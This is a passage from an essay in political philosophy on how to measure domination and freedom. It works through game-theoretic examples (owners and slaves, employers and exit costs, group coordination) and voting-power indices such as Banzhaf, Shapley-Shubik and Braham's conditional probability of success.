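Suppose an owner must cross the lawn in the blazing sun and speak to his foreman to stop his slave from going out. This takes a little effort, say *c* = 1. His slave may not know whether he cares enough to make the walk, so she has reason to plead with him and keep him in a good mood. If it became common knowledge that he would never bother, she could stop. The types who would cross the lawn are therefore not ignorable, and he dominates her.

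For the flatmate, the penalty for interfering is a long prison sentence, say *c* = 1,000. Only a deranged flatmate would interfere despite that, and B doesn't plan her days around the possibility that she lives with one. If it became common knowledge that he wasn't deranged, life in the flat wouldn't change. So the law can protect her without making interference impossible, as long as the only people it fails to deter are those nobody takes into account.

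In Ingham and Lovett's most instructive case, a husband has the legal power to forbid his wife to take a job. She may be certain that he would never use it. But employers who are less certain have little reason to recruit her, and because she expects this, she has little reason to learn a trade. Even if the employers were certain too, she might not know it. And if she did know, the local college might not know that she did, and so might not invite her to enrol. If the husband's goodwill were common knowledge, they would all act differently, so he dominates her even if she puts the probability of his interfering at zero.

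This improves on the probabilistic measures of Carter and Kramer. The wife loses opportunities because her husband has the power to interfere, although he never does and never will. A measure that counted only his expected interference would show no loss.

### Two people who have to act together

In the group version of the game, two people choose simultaneously whether to join an intervention, which works only if both do. Each loses *c* by joining, whether or not the intervention works, and gains *v* if B gives up. Suppose the two are customers who would both like to keep a stranger out of the restaurant, with *c* = 1 and *v* = 3. If they both stand in the doorway, she leaves. Otherwise, she walks in. The table gives their payoffs, with the first customer's listed first.

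| | Second customer blocks the door | Second customer stays seated |
|---|---|---|
| First customer blocks the door | 2, 2 | −1, 0 |
| First customer stays seated | 0, −1 | 0, 0 |

Each does best by getting up if they expect the other to get up (2 rather than 0), and by staying seated if they expect the other to stay seated (0 rather than −1). So there are two equilibria, one where both get up and one where both stay seated.

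Even if *v* is raised to 3,000, staying seated is still an equilibrium. Each of them would gain 2,999 if they acted together but lose 1 by getting up alone. In that equilibrium they will not intervene however much they care, so the second condition for an ability fails. The condition holds in the other equilibrium.

The example makes it easier for the customers to act together by assuming that each knows what the other wants. In an appendix, Ingham and Lovett suppose instead that each knows only his own *v* and that each value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. With *c* = 1/4, there is an equilibrium in which each person joins in only if his own *v* is at least 1/2. Each then expects the other to join in half the time, so his expected gain from joining in is *v*/2, which is at least *c* only if *v* is at least 1/2. Someone with *v* = 0.4 would join in if he were sure the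 other would too, but he stays in his seat because he might be the only one. There is still an equilibrium in which nobody ever joins in.

Real strangers face greater obstacles to acting together. Blocking a door rarely takes everyone in the room, so each customer can hope that others will do it, and a customer who tried to start the blocking would risk the disapproval of the rest. Ingham and Lovett conclude that by far the most realistic equilibrium is one in which nobody gets up, and that such customers do not dominate the woman at the door.

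### Latent teams

Ingham and Lovett call a group that meets both conditions a "team" and one that cannot solve its coordination problem a "mere multitude". Lovett has since defined a "latent team" as a group that has solved the coordination problems that kept it from acting together, or is just about to.

Lovett and Pettit suppose that any two residents near a park could attack a woman who jogs there every evening, but none could do so alone. Two residents who both want to attack her still need to know of each other's wish, and they need an obvious plan, such as a time and place to meet. Neither can easily sound out the other, because proposing a mugging to a neighbour is a considerable risk in a healthy society.

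In other places the awareness and the plan already exist. Lovett and Pettit give the example of a Black customer who enters a café full of white customers in the early twentieth-century American South. Everyone there knows that if one person orders him out, the others will back that person up. The white customers dominate him even if they let him drink his coffee in peace. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that a homeless man who walks into an expensive restaurant today to use the toilet is in a similar position.

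Ingham and Lovett treat the Dalit at the well the same way. If every villager rejects caste and believes that the others do too, a villager who privately changed his mind would expect no support, so the group has no ability to interfere. But if it is common knowledge that people in the region usually enforce caste rules, the Dalit has to behave as if the villagers will enforce them, and they dominate him even if everyone at the well that day rejects caste.

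Simpson's example of the three masters is harder to deal with. Lovett and Pettit, to whom Simpson replied in *Freedom and Trust* (2019), say that his description leaves out whether the masters could coordinate if they wanted to. If they could, they already dominate the slave. Otherwise they don't, though they might become able to coordinate so easily that she would still have reason to fear them. Lovett and Pettit say her fear would then come from the probability that the masters will gain an ability, not from one they already have. The distinction makes little practical difference to the slave, who has to flatter all three masters in both cases.

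The argument also depends on how hard it is for strangers to combine. Simpson thinks readers in rich, stable countries underestimate how easily crowds form. He wrote his article in Ahmedabad, an Indian city where people still remembered anti-Muslim riots from years before. Lovett and Pettit agree that spontaneous violence is common in some societies. They think this shows that people there are less free, and that governments elsewhere have achieved something by making it rare.

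### Why citizens can still control a government

If strangers lack the ability to act together, Simpson's dilemma suggests that citizens lack it too. Ingham and Lovett answer that elections, petitions and protests let citizens coordinate, and that a good political culture makes each citizen confident that enough others will take part. Then only officials who don't mind losing office or going to prison would still break the law, and the possibility of such officials can normally be ignored. Under the old European monarchies, people could in principle have risen up together, but they usually had no means of coordinating, and successful revolutions were rare.

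Lovett and Pettit add that being able to resist a government doesn't mean people can gang up on an individual. The norms that lead citizens to resist an abuse of power would also lead them to oppose anyone who tried to mobilise a crowd against a neighbour.

This is convincing for a neighbour chosen at random. It is less convincing for members of an unpopular minority, because the white customers in the café might have been ready to resist a government that abused its power over white people. A population can act as a team against both its government and its minorities, so the fifth step of Simpson's argument does not hold in general, though it may hold in particular societies.

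Popular control also leaves someone with discretion. If the people don't decide whether to ban gambling, their legislators will, and Ingham and Lovett leave open whether the legislators' discretion amounts to some degree of domination. Simpson doubts that one citizen's tiny share of influence gives her any control. Whether it does is partly a question about voting power.

### An owner whom everyone trusts

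The ignorable-type test compares what people do now with what they would do if a certain fact became common knowledge. If the fact is already common knowledge, the two are the same. Suppose everyone knows that an owner would never cross the lawn to stop his slave, everyone knows that everyone knows this, and so on. The slave doesn't flatter him, and shopkeepers and employers deal with her as they would with anyone else. Announcing his preferences would change nothing, so his harmful types are ignorable and she counts as free under the test, although the law still allows him to whip her.

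Ingham and Lovett hold that a slave is unfree whether or not her master is benevolent, but they derive this from "background assumptions about the master-slave relationship". Presumably one of these is that nobody's goodwill is ever common knowledge. The case of the husband supports them, since everyone being privately certain of something is much weaker than its being common knowledge. But this shows only that the trusted owner is rare. Carter and Shnayderman defended their own measure in the same way, by saying that a slave who was almost certain to be left alone was unrealistic.

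A better defence is that an owner's preferences may change, or the slave may get a new owner. If people know only what her owner is like today, she would still live differently on learning that he would never change, sell her or leave her to a crueller heir. She might marry or save money, for example. So she counts as free only if it is common knowledge that every owner she ever has will be kind. This makes the exception very small but does not remove it.

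The problem arises because the definition does not depend on why a type is ignorable. B's flatmate is harmless because of the law and the trusted owner because of his character, but the test treats them alike. Lovett could hardly accept this, because in his reply to Simpson, written with Pettit, he agrees that virtuous self-restraint does not remove domination. He and Ingham could require that something other than the powerful person's own goodwill make his harmful types ignorable. That would give the right answer for the owner, but it would raise a problem for the village where everyone has rejected caste. Each of those villagers is kept from acting by his belief in the others' convictions, so the Dalit's freedom does seem to depend on his neighbours' virtue, as Simpson said.

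Simpson considers a slave who knows that her master won't interfere and therefore has no reason to be obsequious. He thinks the relationship is still corrupt because she is subordinate, not because she is unfree. Here he follows Kolodny, who argues in *The Pecking Order* (2023) that people have a claim against being set beneath others in a social hierarchy. According to Icardi's *Relations of Inferiority and Structural Domination* (2025), Kolodny takes republicans to believe that someone who can interfere with you dominates you even if you know they won't, and Kolodny finds this view too demanding. That description fits Pettit better than Ingham and Lovett, under whose test an owner can count as not dominating if enough people know enough about him.

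Icardi defends republicans by appealing to the philosopher Dorothea Gädeke, who distinguishes power that comes from a lucky opportunity from power that comes from a person's place in society. A mugger who happens to find someone alone in a park has only an opportunity, and on Gädeke's view he doesn't dominate his victim unless something like sexism or racism supports his power. The distinction implies that the trusted owner dominates his slave because the law makes him her owner, whatever anyone knows about his character. It also explains why the customers in the segregated café dominate a Black man, while customers elsewhere don't dominate anyone at the door.

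Kolodny (2025) replies in *Individualism, Systematic Domination, and Democratic Representation* that Gädeke has really given an account of hierarchy. He thinks worries about domination are an "unstable amalgam" of a wish for protection against invasion and an objection to being treated as inferior. The case of the trusted owner's slave seems to support him, since she is as safe as anyone could be and still has an obvious complaint. But Pettit points out that inferiority, as Kolodny understands it, depends on how the two parties behave. It requires the stronger to use or welcome his power, or the weaker to submit to it, so an owner could presumably end it by declining to use or endorse his power while keeping his legal title.

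### People who are feared without good reason

The test can also find domination where there is none. Suppose a man who once served a sentence for burglary moves into a new street. He has no wish to steal again and faces the same penalties as everyone else, but his neighbours fit new locks. They wouldn't have done so if his intentions had been common knowledge, so his burgling types are not ignorable, and by this test he dominates the street. The test would give the same result for a man whom the neighbours feared only because of his race.

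Ingham and Lovett acknowledge that their test depends on local culture, and they compare it with Pettit's eyeball test. But Pettit asks whether people have good reason for fear or deference, and he explicitly sets aside the fears of the excessively timid. Adding the same condition to the definition of an ignorable type would clear the new neighbour. Applying the test would then require judging which precautions are reasonable, as well as observing people's conduct.

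### Could the cost of interfering measure degrees?

Ingham and Lovett's model classifies a person as either dominated or not, without degrees. If a reform made an owner walk to the next village instead of across the lawn to interfere with his slave, the model would still classify the slave as dominated and show no improvement. The obvious remedy is to use *c* as the measure, so that people are less dominated the more burdensome it is for others to interfere with them. This would represent only the obstacles to interference, the last of the five respects in which Pettit thinks domination varies, but it has the advantage that an owner's kindness doesn't affect it.

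But it needs a unit, because multiplying all of an owner's payoffs by ten makes *c* ten times larger without changing anything he does. We could express *c* in money and compare it with the same range of preferences for every owner. Suppose the most that owners would pay to keep a slave at home is spread evenly between $0 and $1,000. If intervening costs $10, 99 per cent of them would do it. A $400 fine reduces the figure to 60 per cent, and a $990 penalty reduces it to 1 per cent. But if the range ran to $10,000, about 90 per cent would intervene despite the $990 penalty, and the model doesn't determine which range is right.

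How hard it is for the owner to interfere also doesn't measure how much the interference harms the slave. Selling her child may be no more trouble for him than refusing her an afternoon in town, so a full measure would have to include what she stands to lose.

For groups, *c* alone doesn't determine whether they have any power, since the two customers in the restaurant face the same cost in both equilibria. A better candidate is the weakest preference that would lead someone to act. For a single owner, this threshold is *c*. For the two people in the appendix who are unsure of each other, it is 1/2, twice the cost of joining in, so their doubts protect B as much as doubling the penalty would. For strangers who each expect the others to stay seated, no preference is strong enough, so the threshold is infinite. Calculating the threshold requires knowing what the members of a group expect of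 one another, which we can't work out from the payoffs alone.

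## An employer and an employee: dependence as the cost of leaving

An employer's power over an employee depends on what it costs him to interfere with her, and also on what she would lose by leaving. The sociologist Richard Emerson made that loss central to his theory of power in *Power-Dependence Relations* (1962). He defined A's power over B as the amount of resistance from B that A could overcome, and argued that it equals B's dependence on A:

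P(A over B) = D(B on A).

B's dependence on A rises with how much B wants what A controls, and falls as it becomes easier to get elsewhere. The owner of the only well in a village has great power over his thirsty neighbours, but much less over one who has dug her own well. He has this power even if he never asks for anything in return, so Emerson's account applies to a kindly owner as much as to a cruel one.

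Emerson gave no unit for measuring dependence. Lovett measures it by exit cost, which is what a person would lose by leaving a relationship for the best alternative. He counts the costs the person perceives, so a wife who wrongly believes she would lose her children by leaving is still dependent on her husband. Dependence is only one of his conditions for domination.

### A job worth 100

Suppose an employee values her job at 100, taking everything about it into account. The next best job is worth 95 to her, but finding it and moving would cost her 20. Her exit cost is therefore

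100 − (95 − 20) = 25.

Her employer can make the job worse by up to 25 before she will leave, for instance by cutting her pay or giving her the shifts nobody wants. If the cost of moving to another job were only 2, he could worsen it by no more than 100 − (95 − 2) = 7. The two jobs are the same in both cases, so most of his power in the first case comes from how hard it is for her to move.

This measure counts the kindly owner's slave as dependent. If running away means hunger and recapture, her exit cost is enormous however gently he treats her. Oddly, though, generosity increases the measure. If the employer improves the job from 100 to 120, the employee's exit cost rises from 25 to 45. He can now take more away from her, but the extra 20 is what he has just given her. The lowest level he can push her down to is still 75, and that floor is a better guide to his power because it doesn't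 depend on how well he is treating her at the moment.

Neither number measures whether the employer is free to use his power as he pleases. Judged only by the cost of leaving, a patient halfway through an operation would be in a worse position than the employee, because the patient cannot leave at all.

### Competition, basic income and unions

Competition between employers lowers exit costs by improving the next best offer and making it easier to find. If a firm across the street offers the employee a job worth 99 and moving there costs her 2, her exit cost falls to 3. Adam Smith made a similar point in *The Wealth of Nations* (1776). A tradesman with a thousand customers owes something to all of them but does not depend on any one of them.

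A basic income, which the state pays to everyone unconditionally, lowers the exit cost less directly. The employee would receive it in either job, so it doesn't change the difference of 5 between them, but it can make the time between jobs easier to bear. Suppose 15 of the original search cost of 20 comes from weeks without pay, and a basic income removes 10 of this. The search cost falls to 10 and the exit cost to 15. The effect may be much larger for someone with no other job to go to, who might otherwise lose her home. Unemployment benefit can do more for the same money because it goes only to people without work, but people who quit are not eligible under many schemes.

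Unions mainly change the employer's side of the relationship. Replacing one employee might cost him 5, but if all 50 walk out together, he may lose his whole output. Emerson counted such coalitions among the ways weaker parties can rebalance a relationship. A union may also win a contract that forbids dismissal without good reason. The employee would still lose 25 by leaving, but her employer could no longer treat her however he liked short of driving her to leave. Measuring only her exit cost would therefore miss much of what the union has achieved for her.

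Each party has an exit cost, and lowering one party's can make the other more dependent. In a country where wives can rarely find paid work, a law that lets either spouse leave without supporting the other lowers the husband's exit cost and gives his wife more reason to keep him happy. A company that can easily move abroad has a similar hold over a town that relies on its jobs.

### Leaving one employer, but needing some employer

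In *Capitalism, Class Conflict, and Domination*, the political theorist Samuel Arnold argues that capitalists dominate workers even when workers have an unconditional income and plenty of employers to choose from. He begins from the socialist complaint that workers can leave any particular capitalist but must work for some capitalist to live. In Marx's version, workers belong to the capitalist class as a whole.

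The employee with an exit cost of 7 illustrates the complaint. She would lose only 7 by changing employers, but if she has no other means of support and values life without a job at 0, she would lose 100 by giving up employment altogether. More competition reduces the first loss but may leave the second unchanged.

It is less clear who dominates her. If the employers had secretly agreed to keep wages down, they would be a group able to act together, and Ingham and Lovett's account could treat them as a dominator. Employers who compete for staff have no such agreement. Arnold answers by defining power as arbitrary when nothing forces its holder to track the interests of the people subject to it. His university library can fine him, for example, but public rules make it use that power for its patrons' benefit, so it doesn't dominate him. Competition pushes employers to act against their workers'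 interests, because rivals will drive them out of business unless they keep wages low and work intense.

This argument fits awkwardly with the idea that domination means depending on someone's will. Arnold himself grants that individual capitalists lack real discretion over such matters, and an employer who cannot raise wages without going bankrupt is hardly imposing his will by keeping them low. The argument is more convincing where the market leaves employers free to choose. Competition does not force a boss to harass his staff, press them to attend political rallies or send them to collect his dry-cleaning. But these are also the abuses that a low exit cost protects against, since an employee can leave for a boss who does not commit them.

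So the cost of leaving one employer is a reasonable guide to that employer's personal power. The cost of leaving employment altogether reflects a vulnerability that no single employer controls, and a generous basic income would reduce this cost more than the first. Arnold would still not consider the problem solved, partly because he thinks capitalists also have arbitrary power over politics.

### Dependence inside a game

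*Dependence in games and dependence games* (Grossi and Turrini 2011) defines dependence without using exit costs. Player *i* depends on player *j* for an outcome if *j*'s move in that outcome is a best response for *i*, meaning that no other move by *j* would be better for *i*, given what everyone else is doing. In a stronger version, *j*'s move must be the best one for *i* whatever the others do.

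Suppose an employer has promised a bonus for careful work. The employee can work carefully or skimp, and the employer can pay the bonus or withhold it. The employee's payoffs are listed first.

| | He pays | He withholds |
|---|---|---|
| She works carefully | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| She skimps | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each gains by letting the other down, whatever the other does. In the only equilibrium, therefore, she skimps on her work and he withholds the bonus, although both would prefer careful work and a bonus. She depends on him for that better outcome because paying is the move she would choose for him, and he depends on her in the same way to work carefully. Grossi and Turrini call such an outcome reciprocal, and show that reciprocal outcomes are those that would be equilibria if the players could choose moves for one another. Two people with a reciprocal outcome therefore have something to trade.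 Here, they would end up with careful work and a bonus if she could decide whether he paid and he could decide how she worked.

The definition uses only the order in which players rank the outcomes, so it needs no unit for comparing their losses. But it gives only a yes or no, so it cannot distinguish an employee whose exit cost is 25 from one whose exit cost is 7. It also applies only to outcomes in which the other person behaves as one would wish. A slave depends on her owner for a peaceful walk to market, but if he has her whipped on the way, she does not depend on him for that outcome, because she would not have chosen that move for him. The definition also treats a patient's dependence on her surgeon for a successful operation the same way as the slave's dependence on her owner for the walk. It identifies who needs whom, which is useful for predicting coalitions, but it was not meant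 to test for domination.

### Do equal powers cancel out?

The employee and employer in the bonus game depend on each other equally. Emerson defined a person's power advantage as the difference between the two powers, so neither has an advantage here. But he denied that equal powers neutralise each other. Two business partners who would each lose 80 by parting can ask far more of each other than two acquaintances who would each lose 2, though the difference is 0 in both cases. Emerson therefore kept track of the average dependence in a relationship as well as the difference.

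Schmidt's two gunslingers raise the same problem for domination. He holds that they dominate each other although their powers are equal, since neither law nor fear of revenge restrains them. The philosopher Callum Zavos MacRae, in *Does domination require unequal power?*, replies that accepting this would mean giving up much of what theorists say about domination. Neither gunslinger has a lower status than the other, so theorists could no longer describe domination as subjugation or as being unable to look others in the eye. They would also find it harder to explain what is wrong with a kindly master or a decent husband in a patriarchal society, because inferiority seems to be an important part of those cases. And they would find it harder to maintain that domination is always objectionable, since MacRae thinks some arbitrary power between equals gives nobody grounds for complaint. He allows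 that someone could accept all this, but thinks it would be a radical revision of the concept.

MacRae is right that the slave of a kindly owner has a complaint about her status that neither gunslinger shares. But one gunslinger can be killed tomorrow because the other is in a bad mood, and her ability to kill him first does not make her less subject to his will. Pettit writes that, in contemporary versions of the Roman view, any degree of domination reduces a person's freedom. On that view, her ability to threaten the other gunslinger's freedom does not restore her own.

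Schmidt also used the case to argue that relational egalitarianism, the view that justice requires people to relate to one another as equals, cannot object to mutual domination. Andreas Bengtson disagrees in *Republicanism and/or Relational Egalitarianism?* (2022), arguing that on a plausible understanding the view does object to it. In *Unjust equal relations* (2024), Bengtson finds that only some versions of the view allow that equal relations can be unjust. So people who care mainly about equality can still regard equal power as potentially harmful.

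A measure should therefore record each person's power separately and show the difference, if at all, as an additional number. One person's power can still reduce another's, but only by deterring the other from using it. If an employee's resignation in the middle of a project would cost her employer 30, he has good reason not to provoke her for a gain of 10. A gunslinger's skill gives him no such protection, because he cannot shoot back once he is dead. A measure should include this kind of counter-power in the cost of interfering, because that is what it changes.

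### Harm divided by its cost

Unsigned draft notes on HackMD, a document-sharing website, propose a measure that includes the cost of leaving. Their author is probably Jeff Jacobs, who teaches data science at Georgetown University and has written about computational political theory. He has posted online notebooks on closely related subjects, including "Power Measures in Normal-Form Games". He lists no article on the measure among his publications, and there seems to be no published version.

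The notes start from a game's equilibrium and consider each move by which player A could depart from it while B keeps to her equilibrium move. For each departure, A's capacity to dominate B is

C = B's loss ÷ A's own loss,

and A's overall score is usually the largest of these ratios. The software developer Vitalik Buterin uses the same ratio, under the name "griefing factor", to assess attacks on blockchains.

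The example in *Axioms and Theorems of Republican Liberty* has one player who can intervene or do nothing, and another who can only do nothing. If the first is an employer and the second an employee, the payoffs are as follows.

| | Employer | Employee |
|---|---|---|
| He does nothing | 0 | 0 |
| He intervenes, first game | −1 | −5 |
| He intervenes, second game | −1 | −10 |

In both games he does best by doing nothing, so both get 0. His capacity is 5/1 = 5 in the first game and 10/1 = 10 in the second. The measure therefore counts power that he never uses. It also reflects exit costs if intervening means firing the employee. Her loss is then how much worse off she would be with her best alternative, and that loss might double if a rival firm closed.

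The ratio is a better measure of power than the powerful person's loss from interfering alone, which would give both games the same score. But both measures depend on the scale chosen for the payoffs, and the ratio also compares two people's losses, which may have no common unit. *Domination Measure*, one of the notes, demonstrates the problem algebraically and proposes to solve it by normalising, or dividing each person's loss by the range of that person's possible payoffs.

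In *Two-Player Model*, the range covers everything A could bring about by changing his own move. In the first game, the employer can leave the employee with 0 or −5, a range of 5, and himself with 0 or −1, a range of 1. His normalised capacity is

(5/5) ÷ (1/1) = 1.

In the second game it is

(10/10) ÷ (1/1) = 1.

The games no longer differ. The same happens whenever A has only two moves and his departure hurts both him and B, because each loss then equals its full range. So A scores 1 whether he can insult B or kill her.

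The capacity also depends on which range is used. A further note, also titled *Domination Measure*, describes two farmers who each choose between corn and tomatoes. In equilibrium the first grows tomatoes, the second grows corn, and both get 5. If the first switched to corn, his payoff would fall to 2 and hers to 4. Suppose that he would get 400 if both switched. His ability to harm her is the same whichever range is used, but his capacity is not. If the range covers every outcome in the game, his capacity is (1/3) ÷ (3/398), or about 44.2. If it covers only outcomes that one farmer could bring about by switching alone, his capacity is 1/3. The range in *Two-Player Model* gives 1.

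We could distinguish a loss of 5 from a loss of 10 by using one scale for everyone, with fixed points such as 0 for death and 100 for a secure and comfortable life. This would bring back the comparison between people that normalising was meant to avoid. But a measure probably cannot show that one employer threatens his staff with more harm than another does unless it compares what their employees stand to lose.

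*Two-Player Model* also takes the difference between the two players' capacities and sets out to prove that it is the only measure to satisfy four axioms. One axiom is blank, and the proof breaks off after its opening lines and could not be completed as the note stands. Another axiom requires a dictator to have infinite capacity. But the note assumes that the game has only one equilibrium. If a dictator is someone whose choice alone settles the outcome, any other choice would then lower his payoff, and dividing by that loss gives a finite capacity.

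*Axioms and Theorems of Republican Liberty* is more careful about subtracting one capacity from the other, and cites Schmidt for keeping the two separate. Suppose each gunslinger would lose 1 by shooting and 1,000 by being shot. Each has a capacity of 1,000, so the difference is 0, the same as for two hermits who cannot affect anyone. Each hermit has a capacity of 0 because *Capacity to Dominate* gives that score to a player who has no other moves.

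### An owner who exploits his slave in equilibrium

A more serious problem is that *Two-Player Model* treats whatever happens in equilibrium as "non-arbitrary". In the first game above, let the employer be an owner and the employee his slave. In Ingham and Lovett's terms, intervening has a cost to him of *c* = 1 and a benefit of *v* = 0, so he leaves her alone and scores 5. Now suppose he becomes cruel or greedy, and *v* rises to 2. Intervening now brings him 2 − 1 = 1, so in the new equilibrium he intervenes and she gets −5. He can depart from this equilibrium only by stopping, which would lower his payoff by 1 and raise hers from −5 to 0. Her "loss" from his stopping is therefore −5, and his score is −5/1 = −5.

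His power over her hasn't changed, but the score has fallen from 5 to −5 because he has started to use it. Normalising the scores to 1 and −1 doesn't fix this. The measure would miss Arnold's employers for the same reason. If competition forces them to keep wages low, low wages are part of the equilibrium, and the measure counts only what they could do beyond that.

The score also falls when an owner has a stronger conscience. If guilt raised his total cost of harming his slave to 100, his score would be 5/100 = 0.05, although the law would protect her no better than before.

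One way to fix this is to divide by *c* alone, leaving out the owner's preferences. Her loss would then have to be measured from what she would have if he did not interfere, whether or not that is the equilibrium. The kind, cruel and guilty owners would all score 5/1 = 5. But we would have to decide what counts as not interfering. Arnold describes the only nearby supplier of a medicine, who can harm a sick person by refusing to sell it. The supplier has great power over her if the baseline is that she gets the medicine, but refusing to sell inflicts no loss if the baseline is that people keep what they own. The payoffs in a game don't determine which baseline is right.

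One of the notes cites *A General Measure of Bargaining Power for Non-cooperative Games*, in which the economists Görlach and Motz (2024) avoid the baseline problem by measuring influence instead of harm. Their measure is based on how much the outcome would change if a player had different preferences. They replace the player's preferences with those of each other player in turn, compare the effect with what it would be if the player were a dictator, and take the average. They prove that no other measure satisfies their axioms, while the HackMD notes contain no such proof for their own measure.

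In one of their examples, player 1 has a 90 per cent chance of being given a whole cake. Otherwise player 2 proposes how to divide it, and neither gets anything if player 1 refuses. Player 2 would propose to keep it all, and player 1 would accept. Player 1 gets 0.9 of the cake on average, but she would get the same whatever she preferred, so her bargaining power is 0. Similarly, a slave whose owner gives her generous presents may live comfortably without having any say in her life.

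However, the measure does not cover a completely indifferent owner. Görlach and Motz assume that every player would rather have everyone share her own preferences than those of at least one other player, and an indifferent owner has no such wish. They also propose a version for judging institutions before anyone's preferences are known, which averages a player's power across the preferences the players might have. This version can reflect what the owner's power would mean if he stopped being indifferent. When applied to voting, it gives the standard indices of voting power.

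## A committee and an allocation of objects: counting the outcomes one person decides for others

A committee member's power depends on how often her vote can change the result, which may have little to do with how many votes she holds. Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik proposed a way to measure this power in *A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of Power in a Committee System* (1954). They warned that a voting system can have a bias its designers neither suspected nor intended, and wanted to predict, for example, how well a proposed system would protect minorities.

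### Fifty, forty-nine and one

Brodie (2011), in *Power in Weighted Voting Systems*, illustrates the problem using a committee whose three members have 50, 49 and 1 votes. A proposal needs 51 votes to pass. A member is critical to a winning group if the group would lose without her.

| Winning group | Total votes | Critical members |
|---|---|---|
| 50 and 49 | 99 | Both |
| 50 and 1 | 51 | Both |
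| 50, 49 and 1 | 100 | Only the member with 50 |

The largest member is critical three times and the other two once each. The Banzhaf index, which John Banzhaf proposed in 1965, divides each member's count by the total of five, so the shares are 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5. The member with 49 votes has no more power than the member with one, because either can give the largest member a majority and neither can pass anything without him. The unscaled version of the index is the probability that a member's vote decides the result if everyone else votes by tossing a coin, which is 3/4 for the largest member and 1/4 for each of the others.

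If the members' votes are added one member at a time, a member's Shapley–Shubik index is the fraction of all possible orders in which that member's votes bring the total to at least 51. The member with the most votes does this in four of the six orders and each of the other two does it in one, so their indices are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6.

As *How Banzhaf Makes a Victor* (de Raaij, Duchin and colleagues, 2026) explains, the voting theorists Dan Felsenthal and Moshé Machover argue that the two indices measure different kinds of power. Banzhaf's index suits members who judge each proposal on its merits and want to influence policy, while Shapley and Shubik's suits members who want to be on the winning side because the winners will divide a prize. Banzhaf's index is more relevant to domination because domination doesn't require a prize.

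A member can even have a vote that never affects the outcome. In the Council of Ministers that governed the European Economic Community from 1958, France, Germany and Italy had 4 votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands 2 each, and Luxembourg 1. A resolution needed 12 votes to pass. Luxembourg's vote could matter only if the others cast exactly 11 in favor, which was impossible because they all had even numbers of votes.

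The same arithmetic is relevant to Simpson's doubt that one citizen's tiny share of influence gives her any control over the state. If everyone has one vote and the others vote by tossing coins, a voter decides the result with probability 1/2 when there are two others, about 8 per cent when there are 100, and about 0.08 per cent when there are a million. If each of the million instead has a 55 per cent chance of voting yes, she has practically no chance of deciding it. Popular control therefore has to come from what citizens can do together, as Ingham and Lovett hold, rather than from each citizen's chance of casting the deciding vote.

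### A veto that hardly counts

In 1967 New York's highest court ruled that a representative's power to affect legislation must roughly match the population he represents. Counties with weighted voting have since used computers to find weights that bring each town's Banzhaf share close to its share of the population. Some decisions in Ontario County need three quarters of the votes, so anyone with more than 25 per cent can block them alone. For these decisions, the best weights de Raaij and colleagues found gave the town of Victor 26.5 per cent of the votes, though it has only 14.1 per cent of the population.

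The index barely reflects this veto. If every member votes by tossing a coin, the yes votes usually come to about half the total and very rarely get close to three quarters. Victor's refusal then seldom matters, because the proposal would have failed anyway. The International Monetary Fund is a similar case. For decisions that needed 85 per cent of the votes, the United States had 17.5 per cent, enough for a veto, but only 6.5 per cent of the Banzhaf power.

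De Raaij and colleagues propose assuming that each member votes yes with a probability equal to the required majority, here 75 per cent. Close votes then become common, and power follows voting weight much more closely. This is a sensible fix for a county board, but it does not resolve the difficulty for domination, because Victor could block a proposal that everyone else supported, however rarely that happened. An index that averages over other people's votes gives little weight to unlikely uses of power, much as Carter and Kramer's measure does.

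### Needing other people's consent

The philosopher Matthew Braham applies the mathematics of voting to what a single person may do. In *Measuring Specific Freedom* (2006), he measures someone's freedom to perform an action as her "conditional probability of success". This is the probability that she belongs to a coalition able to bring the action about, given that she attempts it:

freedom = P(she attempts it and her coalition is strong enough) ÷ P(she attempts it).

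A coalition is everyone who takes the same side, even if they have not coordinated, so the measure does not settle whether an unorganised group can dominate anyone.

Suppose a woman needs the consent of at least two of her three housemates to keep a dog. If each is equally likely to say yes or no, she gets enough consent in four of the eight possible combinations of answers, so her freedom to keep the dog is 1/2.

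An earlier version, Braham's *Freedom, Power, and Success* (2004), uses a similar case against Carter's definition, on which a person is unfree if some other agent prevents her from acting. When all three housemates refuse, no single housemate is preventing her, because she would still be one vote short if one of them agreed. Only a group is preventing her, so Braham concludes that freedom depends on the power of groups.

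His measure gives a surprising result when the rule changes. He suggested that later work should examine how easily a change in other people's behaviour could take away a freedom, and the last column of the table applies that suggestion.

| Whose consent she needs | Probability that she may keep the dog | If she may, probability that one housemate could reverse this alone |
|---|---|---|
| One particular housemate | 1/2 | 1 |
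| Any two of the three | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| All three | 1/8 | 1 |

She is as free under a dictator as under a majority vote, and least free when several people each have a veto. Braham accepts this and replies that anyone who objects is rejecting negative freedom as Berlin understood it.

The last column partly measures what republicans object to. With 99 housemates and 50 needed, her freedom would still be 1/2, but one person could withdraw it in only about 16 per cent of the cases where she had it, whereas a dictator could always withdraw it. Braham notes that someone who is free in Pettit's sense succeeds whatever the others choose, so that person's score is 1 under any assumption about the others' behaviour.

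### Choosing for oneself and for others

In *Power and freedom in mechanisms*, Basteck and Lojkine (2026) count outcomes instead of averaging over votes. A mechanism selects an outcome based on everyone's reported preferences. Basteck and Lojkine consider only strategy-proof mechanisms, in which nobody can gain by misreporting her preferences.

A person's menu is the set of outcomes she could bring about by changing her own report while everyone else's stays fixed. Her freedom is the menu of outcomes she can select for herself, and her power over others is the menu she can select for them. If a menu contains only one outcome, she has no influence over that outcome.

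In a yes-or-no vote, a member's menu contains two outcomes if her vote is decisive and one if it isn't, so its expected size is 1 plus the probability that she is decisive. If the other members vote by coin toss, that probability is her Banzhaf measure, which makes the Banzhaf measure a special case of the menu count. In the committee with 50, 49 and 1 votes, the expected sizes are then 1.75, 1.25 and 1.25.

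Now suppose three colleagues, Ruth, Sam and Tess, each choose an office, in that order. One office is large, one is medium and one is small. Sam and Tess both prefer larger offices.

| Ruth takes | Sam gets | Tess gets |
|---|---|---|
| Large | Medium | Small |
| Medium | Large | Small |
| Small | Large | Medium |

Ruth can select any of three offices for herself, and she can select three different combinations for the other two colleagues. For Sam alone, she can select only two outcomes, the large office or the medium one. Whichever office Ruth takes, Sam has a menu of two for himself, and his choice decides which of those two Tess gets. Tess takes what is left, so she has a menu of one and no power over anybody. The colleagues' menus for themselves have 3, 2 and 1 entries, and so do their menus for the others.

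The numbers match because the procedure has two properties:

- Non-bossiness means that nobody can change what others get without changing what she gets herself.
- Non-autarky means that nobody can change what she gets without changing what at least one other person gets.

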